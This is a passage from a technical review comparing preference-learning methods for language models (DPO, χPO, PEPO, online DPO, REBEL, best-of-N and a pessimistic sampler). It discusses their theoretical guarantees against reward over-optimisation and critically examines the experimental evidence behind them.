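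The theorems assume that the learner minimises its loss exactly, so they don't include the number of passes through the data. More passes bring the model closer to the minimum, and DPO's performance worsens as the model gets closer. DPO's good result after one pass therefore seems to depend on stopping early, since its loss puts no limit on the log ratios.

Comparing the methods at the same β favours χPO when over-optimisation is the main danger, because its penalty is stronger. Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence and found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy. χPO keeps this advantage even when its β is 0.005 and DPO's is 0.05, because for rewards between 0 and 1, the theoretical limit on the log ratio of the best regularised policy is then 5.3 for χPO and about 20 for DPO.

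DPO runs with β above 0.05 could show whether the type of penalty matters or only its strength, but the table has none. At their best settings, the two methods are tied within the error. The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* are better evidence for the chi-squared penalty itself because they used the best strength for each penalty.

### Squared and logistic losses

Agarwal and colleagues also used TL;DR, with a T5 model of 770 million parameters. They compared DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, trying β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the resulting summaries with those of the starting model.

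Both losses improved the summaries at a similar speed at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. If the dataset had the same 93,000 comparisons as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 steps of 32 comparisons each are about 0.7 passes. DPO peaked after about half a pass in that experiment, so the timing is similar in the two studies, even though they used different models and judges.

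According to the theory, this happens because the logistic loss becomes flat when implicit reward differences are large. At the end of training, the average difference in log ratios between the two responses in a pair was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues report a curvature of 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss, but these figures omit the factor β² in the theorem's constant. With the values of β used for their main results, including it gives 0.0000066 for DPO (β = 0.1) and 0.5 for the squared loss (β = 0.5). The squared loss is then about 76,000 times as curved as DPO's, rather than 3,000 times.

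These measurements fit the explanation, but they were taken after the collapse and don't show that the flat loss caused it. The theorem also doesn't predict how bad DPO should be at that point, because its bound contains e^W, where W is at least as large as any difference in log ratios, and e^73 is more than 10^31.

The same study also removed the reference policy from the loss by replacing log(π/π_ref) with log π. With the squared loss, this made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, the two versions looked equally good against the starting model. Compared directly, the version without the reference policy was slightly better early on but much worse after about 5,000 steps, when both had already collapsed.

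This is a weak test of the theory, in which the choice matters only through realisability and its effect has no predicted size. All runs included a small KL penalty towards the reference policy, with weight 0.005, so none ignored that policy completely. The judge's instructions also asked for very short summaries, so some of the measured differences may reflect length.

### An ensemble on chat data

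Barla and colleagues ran larger tests on UltraFeedback with Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B, the largest model tested in any experiment described here. They used β = 0.1 for every method. They then used Llama-3-70B to judge the trained models' answers to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark against those of the starting model.

DPO's win rate rose for a few passes and then fell on all the models. PEPO's rose and then levelled off when the ensemble had at least three policies for Llama or two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more policies reduced quality for Zephyr and Mistral, as in the simulation. The table compares PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation, each at its best checkpoint.

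| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

The errors only cover variation between prompts, and each method had a single training run, so part of PEPO's lead of four to five points over χPO could be luck. Both methods also used the same β, which makes it hard to tell whether χPO's penalty was too strong.

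Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO training when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest selects a worse checkpoint than the one with the highest win rate, as expected if held-out comparisons can't be used to detect over-optimisation.

The version of PEPO in these tests differs from the one in the main theorem. Exact rejection sampling slowed as training continued because the policies agreed less, and producing and judging the answers took about 80 hours on one graphics processor. The large tests therefore use a token-by-token approximation, which took about 1.25 hours. They also always select the most likely token, whereas the theorem is about a policy that samples its answers at random. The win rates are therefore weak evidence about the regularised gap, which depends on how a policy spreads its probability.

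### Fresh comparisons against reused ones

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* tests whether DPO does better with new comparisons from the current policy. In the theory, each sufficiently large batch produces a policy with better coverage of the optimal regularised policy, which makes the next batch more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a level set by the batch size.

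The first test trains a Pythia model with roughly a billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation dataset, with β = 0.1. A larger reward model labels the pairs, and GPT-5-mini judges the results. In five training runs, online DPO improved quickly over five rounds, while offline DPO stalled early and got worse after its first pass through the data.

The second test starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and uses prompts from UltraFeedback, with β = 0.05. It measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

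| Policy | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

The gains in successive rounds were 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points. Shrinking gains are consistent with convergence, but three win rates can't establish an exponential rate, particularly since the theorem concerns distance from the best regularised policy rather than win rate.

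The online method also receives more information. In the summarisation test, both methods have the same amount of training, but the online method collects a new set of labels in each of the five rounds, while the offline method reuses the first set five times. Giving the offline method five times as many comparisons from the starting model would show how much of the advantage depends on which model generates the responses.

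*Coverage Improvement* also examines REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in a reward model's scores and penalises it for moving away from the previous round's policy rather than the original one. If every round used the same β and reached the exact solution, K rounds would have the same effect as dividing β by K, so the policy would eventually collapse onto the highest-scoring responses. REBEL's adjusted win rate did peak at 43.8% in round 3 and fall to 42.9% by round 5.

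But compounding can't explain this decline. The experiment used β = 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² in the other three. With exact solutions, the last two rounds would have increased the total weight on the reward by only 0.02%. The more likely cause is the gap between the actual training and the exact solution, which the theory doesn't describe.

### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how N should depend on the quality of the reward model.

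A larger N has a similar effect to a smaller β, because both let the output move further from the reference policy. If no two responses have the same score, the quality percentile u of the best of N has density N·u^(N−1), so no response becomes more than N times as likely as under the reference policy. The best-of-N policy has a coverage coefficient of N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, and a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. The last column of the table gives the β that puts the same limit on probability ratios under a chi-squared penalty, for rewards between 0 and 1.

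| N | Coverage coefficient | KL from reference | β with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 128 | 64 | 3.9 | 0.008 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 8.0 | 0.0001 |

The reward gap has two parts. If N is too small, the sample may contain no response as good as the comparator's. If N is too large, the method increasingly selects responses that the reward model overrates. Let ε be the root mean squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses. The change of measure from the χPO proof bounds the overrating by about √(N/2) · ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, the full bound is, without constants and logarithms,

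C*/N + √N · ε.

For C* = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.43 at N = 10, 0.14 at N = 86 (the best N), and 0.91 at N = 8,192.

Even with the best N, this bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general, although another method can achieve a gap of order √C* · ε. With best-of-N, searching more widely for good responses also weakens the regularisation.

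Their alternative, called InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate β. It samples from the policy that maximises the estimated reward r̂ minus a chi-squared penalty,

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · max{0, (r̂(x,a) − λ)/β},

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose three equally likely responses have estimated rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and β = 0.5. Then λ is 0 and the probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In practice, the method estimates λ from N sampled responses and uses rejection sampling to select one.

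The guarantee has the same three terms as the one for χPO. N must be at least of order R/β, up to logarithmic factors, where R is the reward range. Increasing N further doesn't weaken the bound. Rejection sampling for a KL penalty could take about e^(R/β) draws, which is far more when β is small.

The experiments use questions with known answers, so the true reward is whether an answer is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N with the smallest of four reward models rose and then fell as N grew, as expected, even though the estimated reward kept rising. The pessimistic sampler's accuracy kept increasing. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the starting model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 responses per question.

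| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism helped most with OASST and made no clear difference with the two largest reward models. The pessimistic sampler had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of reward model and benchmark (GSM8K, MMLU and MATH), but many of the differences were within the error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic sampler, because it used the best β for each case while best-of-N used a fixed N. A smaller N would have avoided at least part of the loss with OASST.

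Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that questions with right and wrong answers are a favourable case for best-of-N. A comparator that gives only the reference policy's correct answers, in their original proportions, has the same probability ratio to the reference policy on each of them. Its average and largest ratios are therefore equal, which makes best-of-N with a well-chosen N close to optimal. Other tasks, such as writing proofs that are graded for quality, could show a clearer difference between the methods.

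### Coverage and the source of the data

The guarantee for χPO requires the reference policy to have generated the comparisons. Huang and colleagues' language-model test can't meet this condition, since the TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023. χPO still held up better than DPO there, but the guarantee doesn't cover that result. The tests of PEPO on UltraFeedback have the same mismatch, which PEPO is designed to handle. In the online experiments, the current policy generates the responses, but a reward model labels them. If the higher-scoring response always wins, the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model with any finite reward.

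The theory attributes DPO's decline to poor coverage, yet none of the main results includes an estimated coverage coefficient for a trained language model. A measured KL divergence does provide a lower limit, because Jensen's inequality implies

C^π ≥ exp( KL(π‖π_ref) ).

A policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference therefore has a coefficient of at least 22,000. Estimating the coefficient itself is harder because a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the average, and a sample may miss them.

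The coefficient is easier to estimate on questions with checkable answers. If the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the comparator that gives only the model's correct answers has a coefficient of 5 on that question. At an accuracy of 0.1%, the coefficient is 1,000, so the average over a benchmark depends mostly on the hardest questions. Huang, Block and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per question, which is enough to estimate accuracies that low.
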